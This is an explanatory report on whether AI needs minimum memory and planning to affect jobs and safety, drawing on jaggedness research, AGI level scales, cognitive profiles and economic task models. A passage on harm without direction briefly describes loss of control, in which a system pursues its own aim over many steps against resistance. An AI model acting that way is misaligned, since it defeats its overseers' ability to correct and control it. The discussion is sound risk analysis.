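# How much memory and planning an AI system needs before it affects work, safety and society

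## The claim that AI needs minimum memory and planning skills to have large effects

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can solve problems that defeat specialists yet fail at tasks most people find easy. For example, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions and that ordinary people can work out.

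Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. The term comes from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on management consultants who worked with AI. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the AI substantially improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses the term and describes a related "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

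A high score in mathematics or coding is weak evidence about how much an AI system will change work or public safety. Morris, Altman and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (January 2026) that models whose general ability stays low are less likely to have significant effects on society, safety or the replacement of labour, even when they are very strong in some areas. They added that "some minimal level of memory or planning skill is likely required to have impact", even where mathematical reasoning is quite high.

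That sentence comes late in the paper's discussion section, and nothing in the paper tests it. Morris and colleagues describe their contribution as theoretical, leave the measurement of particular models to later research, and give no figure for the minimum, so the claim is best read as a hypothesis. It is also ambiguous, because "memory or planning" might mean that a system needs both or that either is enough. If a system needs both, one with poor memory and large effects would count against the claim however well it planned. If either is enough, only a system that lacked both would count against it. The list of effects also omits helping workers, though it includes replacing them.

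### Floors, spikes and levels

Morris and colleagues describe a system's abilities as a floor with spikes. The floor is the system's general level of skill, and a spike is a narrow ability far above the rest. They measure jaggedness against the human pattern of abilities, which is itself uneven, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as a human population would count as smooth.

A proposed jaggedness index, *J*, measures how unevenly a model performs across tasks relative to humans. It is the standard deviation of the model's *z*-scores, where *z* = (*x* − μ)/σ, *x* is the model's score on a task, and μ and σ are the human average and standard deviation on that task. Capping *z*, for instance at 3 in either direction, prevents a few extreme results from having too much influence on *J*. In the worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on a mathematics competition where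 human entrants averaged 6.24, and 41% on a set of visual puzzles where people averaged 64.2%. Those results are 1.99 standard deviations above the human average and 1.02 below it, so *J* is 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the human average on the same tests, which lowers *J* to 0.91.

The index *J* measures how much a system's abilities vary, not how strong they are, so a system equally bad at everything has a *J* of zero. *J* alone therefore can't be used to test the claim about memory and planning, and neither task in the example was chosen to isolate those skills. A test would need the separate entries for memory and planning in a model's profile.

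The names of the floor levels come from an earlier paper with the same lead author. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) graded systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. An "Emerging" system equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, so its written English, for example, has to match the median of people fluent in English. "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone.

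A system's level on this scale depends on its minimum performance over *most* tasks, not all of them, and Morris and colleagues declined in 2023 to say what share "most" is. A system could therefore in principle reach "Competent" with a very poor memory, if few of the tasks depended on it. The 2026 paper uses "i.e." to join "the floor is at Emerging" and "the system lacks some minimum of memory or planning", but a system might meet one of these conditions and not the other.

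In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but "Emerging" at most tasks, including mathematics. In their September 2025 revision, they still listed no public system as generally competent. METR's *AGI*, a short guide to definitions from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeats the "Emerging" classification. The judgement about mathematics is clearly out of date, but the overall classification is harder to update because the 2023 paper did not include a benchmark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a protocol for comparing systems with a sample of adults across ten mental faculties, but its published profiles are hypothetical.

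### Two passages in tension with the claim

Morris and colleagues also suggest in the 2026 paper that very jagged systems, with spikes in certain sectors, could transform society long before any system has the floor across all skills that they consider AGI. In their policy section, they suggest that a system might replace labour in some sectors once its floor across all skills is high enough, perhaps "Competent", as long as its spikes match the work.

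These passages are consistent only if different effects have different floors. An "Emerging" floor may be too low for large effects, a "Competent" floor may be enough for some of them, and the true minimum may lie in between. But in 2023 Morris and colleagues wrote that "Competent AGI" probably best matches many existing definitions of AGI. If replacing workers takes a "Competent" floor across all skills, then it takes something close to AGI, and a transformation that arrives long before AGI has to happen another way. It could come through people becoming far more productive, or through misuse or accidents.

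### Kinds of memory, and planning versus execution

"Memory" covers several abilities, and a system can have one without another. The table below uses Burnell and colleagues' definitions of memory, which come from psychology. (Burnell also worked on the jaggedness paper.) The table broadens their definition of planning to include revising a plan that fails, and uses "execution" to mean carrying out a long series of steps.

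| Skill | What it involves | Example at work |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Handling information internally for the task in hand | An accountant holds a subtotal in mind while working out the tax on it |
| Semantic memory | Knowing facts that belong to no particular event | A lawyer knows the time limit for an appeal |
| Episodic memory | Recalling particular events and their order | A salesperson recalls what a client objected to last month |
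| Procedural memory | Retaining the patterns of action behind a skill | A machinist sets up a lathe without consulting the manual |
| Prospective memory | Remembering to act when a moment or cue arrives | A nurse rechecks a patient's temperature at four o'clock, as agreed |
| Planning | Choosing and ordering steps towards a goal, and revising them | A site manager books the electricians before the plasterers and reshuffles when a delivery is late |
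| Execution | Carrying out many steps without losing track | A clerk enters 400 invoices and skips none |

Morris and colleagues do not specify which kind of memory the claim concerns. To be plausible, it must concern the kinds needed to continue work over time, such as memory of what happened last week, how an office does things, and what is due on Friday. It cannot sensibly be about semantic memory, because models already hold an enormous number of facts. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) ranks semantic memory highest for five of the six systems it covers, with action planning among the weakest abilities.

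Psychological labels can hide a difference between AI and people. A model works from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. When a session ends, that text is gone unless software stores it and brings it back, which gives the system persistent memory. Storing a record doesn't necessarily make the system better at its job, and an assistant with a complete file of last month's mistakes might keep making them. Burnell and colleagues define learning as taking in new knowledge and memory as holding on to it, and they note that many current systems learn only during training or within the context window.

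Planning and execution are also separate abilities. Burnell and colleagues distinguish the ability to produce an action from the ability to decide which action to attempt. A worker, for example, may follow a checklist faultlessly without being able to write it. This separation makes failures hard to diagnose. If a system abandons a long task at the twelfth step, it may have planned badly, carried out a good plan poorly, or lost the plan from its context window, and a failure rate alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

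Burnell and colleagues think that a system unable to plan would probably struggle with long, multi-step tasks outside the laboratory, but they add that researchers still need to demonstrate such links empirically. They also hypothesize that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably be unable to do *some* real tasks that most people can do. This hypothesis is weaker than the claim about impact, because a system can fail at some tasks and still have a very large effect through others.

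### Four effects that may have different floors

In the personal essay *On Jaggedness*, Coey distinguishes three cases. Peak ability matters most where one success is enough, because a single correct proof settles a research problem however many attempts failed before it. A system's weakest abilities also matter where the outcome depends on performance across all tasks, and worst-case performance matters where one failure can be catastrophic. AI can have large effects in all three cases, so a single minimum level of memory and planning skill seems unlikely.

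**Helping workers** probably requires the least memory and planning, because the worker can do whatever the AI cannot. Morris and colleagues hypothesise that systems with very uneven abilities will tend to complement human labour, since people keep an advantage wherever the AI is weak. The effect could still be large in AI research, where they note that engineering is a major bottleneck, so a model strong in coding could speed up the field even if it had few research ideas of its own. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models a related case, in which narrow abilities accelerate AI research but not general economic output. However, a model that is good on average can still be hard to use productively if its users cannot tell where it will fail.

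The claim looks most plausible for replacing workers, because an employer who replaces a person needs something that can do all of the job's tasks, including remembering what a customer asked for months earlier. But the suggested level of ability has changed. In 2023, Morris and colleagues associated mass labour displacement mainly with "Expert" general systems, whereas the 2026 paper puts replacement in particular sectors at perhaps "Competent". The 2026 paper also conjectures that smoother systems may have few effects on jobs until they become cheaper than people for the same performance, after which replacement could be rapid and wholesale.

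**Helping a person do harm** resembles helping a worker, because the person supplies the intention and may also supply the plan and the memory. Morris and colleagues wrote in 2023 that below the "Expert" level, risks probably stem more from human actions, and gave the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. On the other hand, according to the 2026 paper, complex catastrophic acts, such as planning a biological attack, rarely rest on one narrow skill and need someone or something to combine reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. The minimum memory and planning the AI needs depends on how much of that combining the person can do.

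**Causing harm without direction** can mean loss of control or an accident. Loss of control, where a system pursues an aim of its own over many steps and against resistance, plausibly takes memory and planning. Morris and colleagues argue that a jagged system which needs people to bridge its gaps poses less of this risk than a smooth one. For accidents, the claim may be backwards, because a system's weakest abilities may cause the harm. The 2026 paper describes a system with superhuman ability in a narrow field but too little common sense to operate safely, which pursues a narrow objective and does not anticipate the consequences. Coey's example is a chatbot that contributes to a user's psychosis. The 2023 paper lists radicalisation among the risks that arise when people get most of their entertainment from recommender systems, and says even a "Competent" narrow system might be enough for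 that kind of use.

### How to test a necessary condition

Morris and colleagues propose a necessary condition: something without which an effect does not occur, though its presence does not guarantee the effect. Let *m* be a system's level of memory or planning, *m\** the supposed minimum, *E* the size of its effect, and *E\** the size that counts as large. The strict version of the claim is then:

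if *E* > *E\**, then *m* ≥ *m\**.

We can test the claim that AI needs minimum memory and planning skills to have large effects by looking for systems below the minimum that have large effects. Only such a system would contradict the claim. A system with an excellent memory and no effect is compatible with it, and so is a system that lacks both an excellent memory and an effect.

An average correlation between memory and economic effects cannot show whether AI systems need a minimum amount of memory to have large effects. If systems with better memory had larger effects, that could be because memory is necessary, because it is merely useful, or because newer models improved at everything together and memory itself contributed nothing. Memory could also be necessary but show no correlation with effects if every system in the sample was already above the minimum.

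The claim is hard to test even directly, for two reasons. It is hedged, so it concerns the probability of a large effect given *m* < *m\**, and a single counterexample weakens it without refuting it. It also gives no value for *m\**, so a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the system must have had the little memory it needed. A fair test requires fixing both *m\** and *E\** before looking at the cases.

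A shortage of counterexamples to this claim would also be weak evidence for it, because other things limit the effects of AI too. A system that is brilliant at mathematics, for example, may have little effect on the world because it lacks memory or because it lacks customers. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay written after OpenAI released its o3 model, argues that no threshold of capability leads to sudden effects. It describes technical advances as "necessary, but not sufficient" and says the economic impact of AI will take decades, because firms have to build products, train staff and reorganise, and governments have to adapt the law. It argues that if inventing steam power had been enough for an industrial revolution, the Roman Empire would have had one. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) adds an economic reason for delay: teams of people with different strengths can outcompete a more capable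 AI whose copies all share the same weaknesses.

A researcher can remove a system's memory, leave everything else unchanged, and see what the system can no longer do. If the system then fails at a task, that is good evidence that it needs memory for that task, but it does not rule out another system getting the same result in another way.

### Model, system, and system with a person

The puzzle games from the beginning of this section show how much depends on whether one counts the software around a model as part of the AI system. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score, it found that the official scaffold, the software that connected the model to the games, discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI replaced it with software that kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, and the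 same model's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the benchmark's organisers later measured a similar gap with a newer model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% when the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% when software preserves its reasoning and compresses long conversations.

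With notes alone, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With its reasoning preserved, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. ARC Prize cautions that the games are closed and predictable, while the real world is open-ended. OpenAI also trains its models to work with retained reasoning, so the skill lies partly in the model and not only in the software.

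Researchers disagree about whether to measure the model alone or the whole system built around it. Morris and colleagues compare the model alone with people working without tools. They call this a simplification and concede that the jaggedness of the whole system, meaning the unevenness of its abilities, may matter more in practice. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system because its parts are increasingly hard to separate. They admit that this has an odd consequence: the same model counts as more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, much as a person would count as more intelligent when given a calculator. A system that looks up a historical date online has shown that it can search, but whether that should count as memory depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

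An AI system may need almost no memory or planning of its own if an employee keeps the notes, decides the order of work and checks the results. People can also get less from a system than it is capable of. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" for the quality of its pictures but thought it might be only "Competent" in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best work.

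The claim therefore has at least three versions, and a counterexample to one may not refute the others. In the first, the model itself must have the minimum memory and planning skills. A model with no persistent memory of its own that has large effects because software keeps its files would refute this version, though the system as a whole might still need to meet the minimum. In the second, the system must meet it, which would be false if a narrow tool with no memory or planning had large effects when used by specialists. The third version also counts the specialists' memory and planning. It is nearly impossible to refute, since in any long piece of work somebody or something has to remember what was done and decide what comes next.

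## Economic theory: how one weak skill limits the value of strong ones

Economists have several models of production in which one badly done task limits the value of all the others. These models help show how much an AI system's strong skills are worth while another skill, such as memory or planning, stays weak. Under most of their assumptions, the weak skill caps the gain from AI and means a person is still needed, but the gain can still be large.

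The models are about tasks, steps and the quality of work, not memory or planning as such. Anyone who applies them to the claim must therefore first decide which tasks a system with a poor memory would do badly.

### When the qualities of tasks multiply

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, proposed a formula for production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks damages the product. The name refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Leaving out capital, the simplest form is

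*Y* = *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where *B* is the value of a flawless product and each *q*, between 0 and 1, is the share of that value that survives one task. Five tasks done at 0.9 preserve 59% of the value. If one of the five drops to 0.2, only 13% survives, and perfecting the other four raises this to just 20%.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that no *q* can exceed 1, so excellent work on one task cannot make up for failure at another. The second is that several low-skill workers cannot replace one high-skill worker, which *O-Ring Theory*, an encyclopedia article, lists as one of the model's two crucial assumptions. This second assumption often fails for AI, because a model can keep attempting a proof until one attempt succeeds, and failed attempts matter little if checking them is easy.

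Coey applies the same formula to people and AI working together. If the tasks are easy to separate, each can go to whoever does it better, and output is the product of the higher score on each task. Suppose a person scores 0.8 on each of three tasks and an AI scores 0.99, 0.99 and 0.2. The person alone preserves 51% of the value and the AI alone only about 20%, so the AI would be a poor replacement. But if the person does the third task and the AI does the other two, together they preserve 78%.

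This result depends on separating the tasks. If the second and third tasks are bundled, the person has to do both, and the joint figure falls to 63%. Coey points out that current bundles of tasks reflect conditions before AI, and that firms have a strong incentive to reorganise jobs so that the tasks can be done separately.

### Weak links and ceilings

A less severe model allows some substitution between tasks, but not much. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine tasks as follows:

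*Y* = (*Y*₁^ρ + *Y*₂^ρ + … + *Y*ₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *Y*₁ to *Y*ₙ are the amounts of each task done, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The paper sets σ below 1, which makes ρ negative and every task essential. If every task but one reaches infinite output, total output equals the output of the remaining task, which the paper calls a weak link.

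How much AI can raise total output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose there are five equally important tasks, and AI can do unlimited amounts of four while the amount of the fifth stays fixed. Output can rise at most fivefold if σ is 0.5, but only by 71% if σ is 0.25. In the second case, a tenfold increase in the four tasks is enough to get nearly all of that gain. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort in software production. Their estimate covers one industry and two inputs rather than five tasks, but it suggests that low values are realistic.

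Jones and Tonetti used the model to explain past growth. They estimate that if American private businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving at the historical rate, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. On this account, making machines better at what they already do is worth much less than extending them to new tasks. For AI, that favours improving the weakest skills over improving the strongest. However, the estimate depends on when machines took over each task, and they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to work out those dates, a step they call "heroic".

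They also simulated two futures. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. Incomes in the model then become infinite around 2060. This is a sharp threshold, but growth accelerates for decades before it, and the effect is far larger than the one Morris and colleagues had in mind.

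### Moving people to the remaining tasks

The ceilings above assume that the amount of human work on the fifth task stays fixed. In practice, people whose tasks a machine takes over can do more of the remaining tasks. If a worker in the five-task example used to divide the day equally and now spends all of it on the last task, the maximum gain rises from 1.7-fold to about 8.5-fold at an elasticity of 0.25, and from fivefold to 25-fold at 0.5. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the whole economy, also lets all human labour move freely by default to the tasks that machines cannot yet do, which weakens the bottleneck.

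Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, examine this movement within a single job. A worker has *h* hours to divide among *n* tasks whose qualities multiply. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through the case in which all tasks are alike. The quality of a manual task is *a* times the hours spent on it, so output is (*ah*/*n*)^*n*. If a machine then does *k* of the tasks at quality θ, the worker spreads the same hours over fewer tasks, and output becomes

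θ^*k* × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

Output can therefore rise even if the machine does a task worse than the worker did. With five tasks, automating one raises output as long as the machine reaches about 41% of the worker's original quality on that task. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. It can raise labour income under partial automation because the tasks left to people become more valuable.

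The size of the effect depends heavily on the formula. Spending a quarter more time on each of four tasks makes each 25% better, and multiplying those improvements raises output 2.4-fold. Few jobs gain this much from extra time. Quality also has no upper limit, unlike in Kremer's version, so a large enough strength in one task can make up for any weakness in another, as long as quality there is above zero.

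Higher output per worker can raise or lower employment, depending on how much demand grows. Imas imagines ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. If lower prices bring in enough new customers, it may hire more. So even when an AI's weak skill means a job still needs people, the number employed in it may change.

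Firms also gain most from automating a job's last remaining task, because they have to keep paying the worker until then. A reader commenting on Imas's essay concluded that workers in such jobs might become steadily more valuable and then lose their jobs almost overnight. Gans, however, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, calls the effect on wages less predictable once full automation becomes credible, because the worker's contribution may be worth more but the firm also has a better alternative to employing the worker.

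### Chains of AI steps with one check at the end

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as an ordered sequence of steps, all of which someone or something must complete. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. The firm can also let AI do several consecutive steps, with a person checking only the last output. They call such a run a chain. If one check takes *t* minutes and step *i* succeeds with probability *q*ᵢ, the expected human time for a chain is

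*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

because the person restarts the chain after each failure. Adding a step saves a separate check, or the manual work, but lowers the chance that the whole run succeeds.

Suppose a job has five steps that each take a person 60 minutes, or 300 minutes in all. Checking a chain of steps done by AI takes a person 30 minutes, whatever its length, and the AI's running time isn't counted. The table shows which plan takes the least human time at different levels of reliability.

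| Steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 | Step 3 | Cheapest plan | Expected human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | One chain of five steps | 51 minutes |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | Two chains around a manual step 3 | 134 minutes |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | Two chains around a manual step 3 | 121 minutes |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | One chain of five steps | 91 minutes |

If each of the five steps has a reliability of 0.9, the chain takes 30/0.9⁵, or about 51 minutes, of the person's time. If the reliability of step 3 falls to 0.2, the full chain takes 229 minutes. The person would do better to complete step 3 by hand and check a two-step chain on either side, which takes 60 + 2 × 30/0.9², or about 134 minutes. Improving the other four steps to 0.99 then saves only 13 minutes, and even perfecting them would leave 120. Restoring step 3 to 0.9 would bring the total back to 51 minutes.

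The weak step therefore caps the gain, and a person still has to do part of the work, but the AI saves more than half of the original time. That counts as a large effect if *E\** is set at halving the labour a job needs, but not if it is set at removing the worker.

Improving step 3 makes no difference until its reliability reaches about 0.34. At that point the single chain takes no longer than the divided plan, and each further percentage point initially saves about four minutes. The person's role changes abruptly, from doing a step and checking twice to checking once, but the total time does not jump. Demirer and colleagues call such switching points "reorganisation thresholds". The returns to improving AI diminish between thresholds and generally jump at each one.

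Giving AI a step can also save time overall even when a person would do that step faster. At a reliability of 0.4, using AI for step 3 alone would take 75 minutes of checking, compared with 60 minutes by hand, but the fastest plan still includes that step in the full AI chain. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, three steps take 35.4 units of time if each is assigned separately to the person or AI, whichever is faster. They take 15.6 units if AI does all three as a chain, although it succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time.

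The position of the weak step matters too. If the unreliable step came last instead of third, a four-step chain followed by manual work would take about 106 minutes instead of 134. Demirer and colleagues measure this with a "fragmentation index", which is higher when the steps AI does well are scattered through the work. Two AI systems with equally uneven skills could therefore affect the same job differently, depending on where in the job their weak steps come.

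The calculation favours AI by assuming that failures are independent, that the person always notices them and that a failed attempt does no damage. It also assumes a fixed checking time, which is optimistic for long chains, although Demirer and colleagues note that chaining still saves time if each added step increases the checking time by less than that step would take on its own.

### Evidence from existing workflows

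Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chaining in two datasets. The first was O\*NET, a US database that divides more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. They combined it with human judgements of which tasks AI could speed up and Anthropic's data on which tasks people use its Claude models for. O\*NET does not record the order of tasks, so they asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to order them. The second dataset came from the American Productivity & Quality Center, whose members document the steps of business processes in the order they carry them out. It contains 13,482 steps in 525 groups of processes, and the researchers matched these steps to the nearest O\*NET tasks.

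The researchers first tested whether the steps people do with AI are adjacent. Runs of such steps averaged 1.45 steps in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages are higher than in randomly shuffled data, but they are close enough to 1 that most runs must have been a single step.

They next compared similar tasks in different occupations. A task was about 11 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task immediately before or after it did. This difference fell to 4 to 6 points when they controlled for the type of occupation or task. With those controls, the use of AI two positions away made no detectable difference. Neighbouring tasks may resemble each other, which would produce some of this pattern without any chaining. The controls make that less likely but do not rule it out.

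The last test concerned fragmentation, or how scattered the AI-suitable steps are within a process. Among the business processes, an increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation went with a decrease of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps done with AI. In O\*NET the estimates were close to zero and not statistically significant. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the better record of task order in the business processes. That is plausible, but the matching was imprecise and left only 4% of the business-process steps marked as done with AI.

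The paper describes all of these results as associations, not causal effects. The usage data are also a weak test of the mechanism, because they show which tasks people brought to Claude, not whether it completed several in a row without a check. The results fit the model but don't establish that chaining explains how firms use AI.

### What people learn by doing the easy tasks

In the chaining example, the person spends the same time on step 3 whether or not they did steps 1 and 2. Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* drops this assumption. It suggests that jobs combine several tasks because doing one makes a worker better at the others, so a machine that takes over the first few can slow the worker down on the rest.

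Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* quotes an example of a programmer who spends half the time writing code and half debugging it. An AI takes over the writing. If the programmer debugs the AI's unfamiliar code at 80% of the usual speed, the work takes 62.5% of the original time, not the expected 50%. At half the usual speed, the AI saves no time. Once AI can also do the debugging, the programmer's unfamiliarity with the code no longer matters, and the work takes none of the programmer's time.

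The same effect would change the best plan for the five-step job. If the person needed 120 minutes for step 3 after leaving steps 1 and 2 to AI, the two-chain plan would take 194 minutes. If doing step 2 by hand restored the person's usual speed on step 3, the total would be about 190 minutes, so doing it by hand would be slightly better even though AI is good at step 2. Trammell concludes more generally that automating the first few tasks in a closely connected group adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them to help with the others, while automating the remaining tasks adds more.

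Of these models, Trammell's most strongly supports the idea that a system with a serious gap may have little effect, because a weak skill can cancel the gain from strong ones even when a person can fill in. How often this happens depends on how much people learn from the tasks they give up, which will vary between jobs.

### Assumptions that create or remove a sharp minimum

A sharp minimum appears most clearly when a firm must give the whole job to either a person or an AI. In the three-task example, the person preserves 51% of the value. An AI with two scores of 0.99 gets none of the work until its third score reaches about 0.52, and then gets all of it. The switch changes employment but hardly affects output. The fixed costs of installing AI have a similar effect, because firms won't pay them until they expect to save enough.

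Dividing the work removes this minimum, since a person can do the weak task. Easy checking weakens it, because repeated attempts can make up for poor reliability. It also disappears if tasks are good substitutes for each other, with σ above 1. Jones's *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* models both cases. Weak links dominate among inputs that depend on each other, but when final goods replace each other easily, total output depends disproportionately on the most productive parts of the economy. An AI that designs one valuable drug can have a large effect through that drug alone, provided someone else tests and manufactures it.

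Differences between firms also smooth out thresholds. Demirer and colleagues show that an economy can behave as if one kind of labour can be substituted for another, even if no single firm can make that substitution. This happens because firms differ in how effectively they use AI, so they find it worthwhile at different points. National statistics can therefore change gradually even if individual workplaces have sharp thresholds.

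### Where memory and planning would enter the models

The effect of a poor memory depends on whether it affects one step or all of them. If the system fails only at a step such as recalling a client's earlier objections, a person can do that step and the 134-minute plan applies. But a system that keeps losing track of its instructions may be unreliable at every step. With the same five steps and equal reliability on each, AI saves no time when reliability is below 0.5, because checking and rerunning its work take longer than doing the work by hand. Above 0.5, the time saved grows quickly. The fastest plan takes about 217 minutes at 0.6, 149 at 0.7, 92 at 0.8 and 51 at 0.9.

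This second case comes closest to the minimum that Morris and colleagues propose, but the minimum here is how reliable the AI must be at a particular kind of work. That depends on the cost of checking and of human labour, so memory that is sufficient for one job could be inadequate for another. If a check took 15 minutes instead of 30, AI would begin to save time at a reliability of 0.25.

Planning may play a different role, because these models assume the firm already knows the steps and their order. A system that cannot plan can therefore look highly productive in them. Where nobody knows the right steps in advance, as in much research, either a person would have to do the planning as a manual step, or the system would have to plan reliably enough for planning to be part of the automated chain.

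Two of the economists' ideas concern memory more directly. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, accounts for the time a worker spends reconstructing what the previous worker did. AI that reduces this loss of context can change how firms divide work into jobs, even if it automates none of the tasks. Better memory could therefore affect employment directly, and not only by making other skills usable. Trammell also considers machines that learn by doing, as workers do, but can cover a wider range of tasks than any one person. If experience at one task improves their performance at others, automating two jobs adds more than twice as much as automating one. That kind of memory raises the limit on what AI can contribute, but smaller gains can come before AI has it.

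## Cognitive profiles of AI systems and of jobs

Applying the economic models to memory and planning requires knowing how weak AI systems are at each skill and how heavily jobs depend on it. Researchers have tried to assess both using the abilities psychologists use to describe people. The AI models they tested had a serious gap in memory for new experience, and most scored low on planning. None of this work establishes the minimum memory or planning a job needs.

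### Scores in ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The definition uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists developed over a century by studying how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

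| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, including planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
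| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Interpreting and producing speech and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The paper behind these numbers describes tasks and gives examples, but has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system against the tasks by hand, so different graders may reach different totals.

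The storage tasks include remembering the name of someone the user met yesterday, recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week. These tasks require memory similar to that needed to continue a piece of work over time, so the two zeros are direct evidence of a gap in the kind of memory that matters for the claim by Morris and colleagues.

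Planning is worth only 1 point of the 100, and GPT-5 earned it. The example task is to arrange a 14-day trip to three cities, given the available flights and a date for meeting a friend. The question includes all the constraints, and nothing goes wrong midway to force a change of plan. On these scores, GPT-5 could plan, at least in this limited sense, but could not store new memories. GPT-5 can therefore test only the version of the claim that requires both skills.

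The total also depends on how one combines the domains. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that it is an arithmetic mean, so each point gained in one domain offsets a point lost in another. A system could therefore reach 90% without storing anything. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this "amnesia" would severely limit the system, and they compare the mind to an engine held back by its worst parts. They recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total.

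A geometric mean penalizes low scores much more heavily. With ten domains each scored out of 100, it is the tenth root of the product of the scores, so GPT-5's zero for storage makes its total zero. If GPT-5 had earned 1% of the storage marks, its total would be 39%. Hendrycks and colleagues describe current models' storage as "near 0%" and score it in whole points, so the difference between 0 and 39% could be due to rounding. The drop to zero results from the formula and is not evidence that real systems have a sharp minimum.

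Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that a low total means small effects. They write that their measurement does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion, and point out that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars. They also list kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and AI that can run cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

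The paper scores only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects the later GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, when it runs inside software that lets it act as an agent, but he gives no new measurement. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. The nine domains other than storage add up to at most 90 points, so such a model would need more than half of the storage points.

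### Workarounds for missing memory

People who use AI often work around its lack of long-term memory. A programmer can put an entire codebase into the context window, and the model will answer as if it had worked on the project for months. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", the use of a strength, here working memory for text, to make up for a weakness. They argue that this workaround is costly, can overload the model's attention, and fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

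Khoja and Hiscott make a similar argument about search. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's context window, which reduces invented facts. They think this compensates for two separate gaps: the model cannot reliably recall everything it learned in training, and it has no memory of its own experience that updates as it works. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers set during training. They think this would take a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models in 2024, whereas ordinary engineering could probably close the other gaps.

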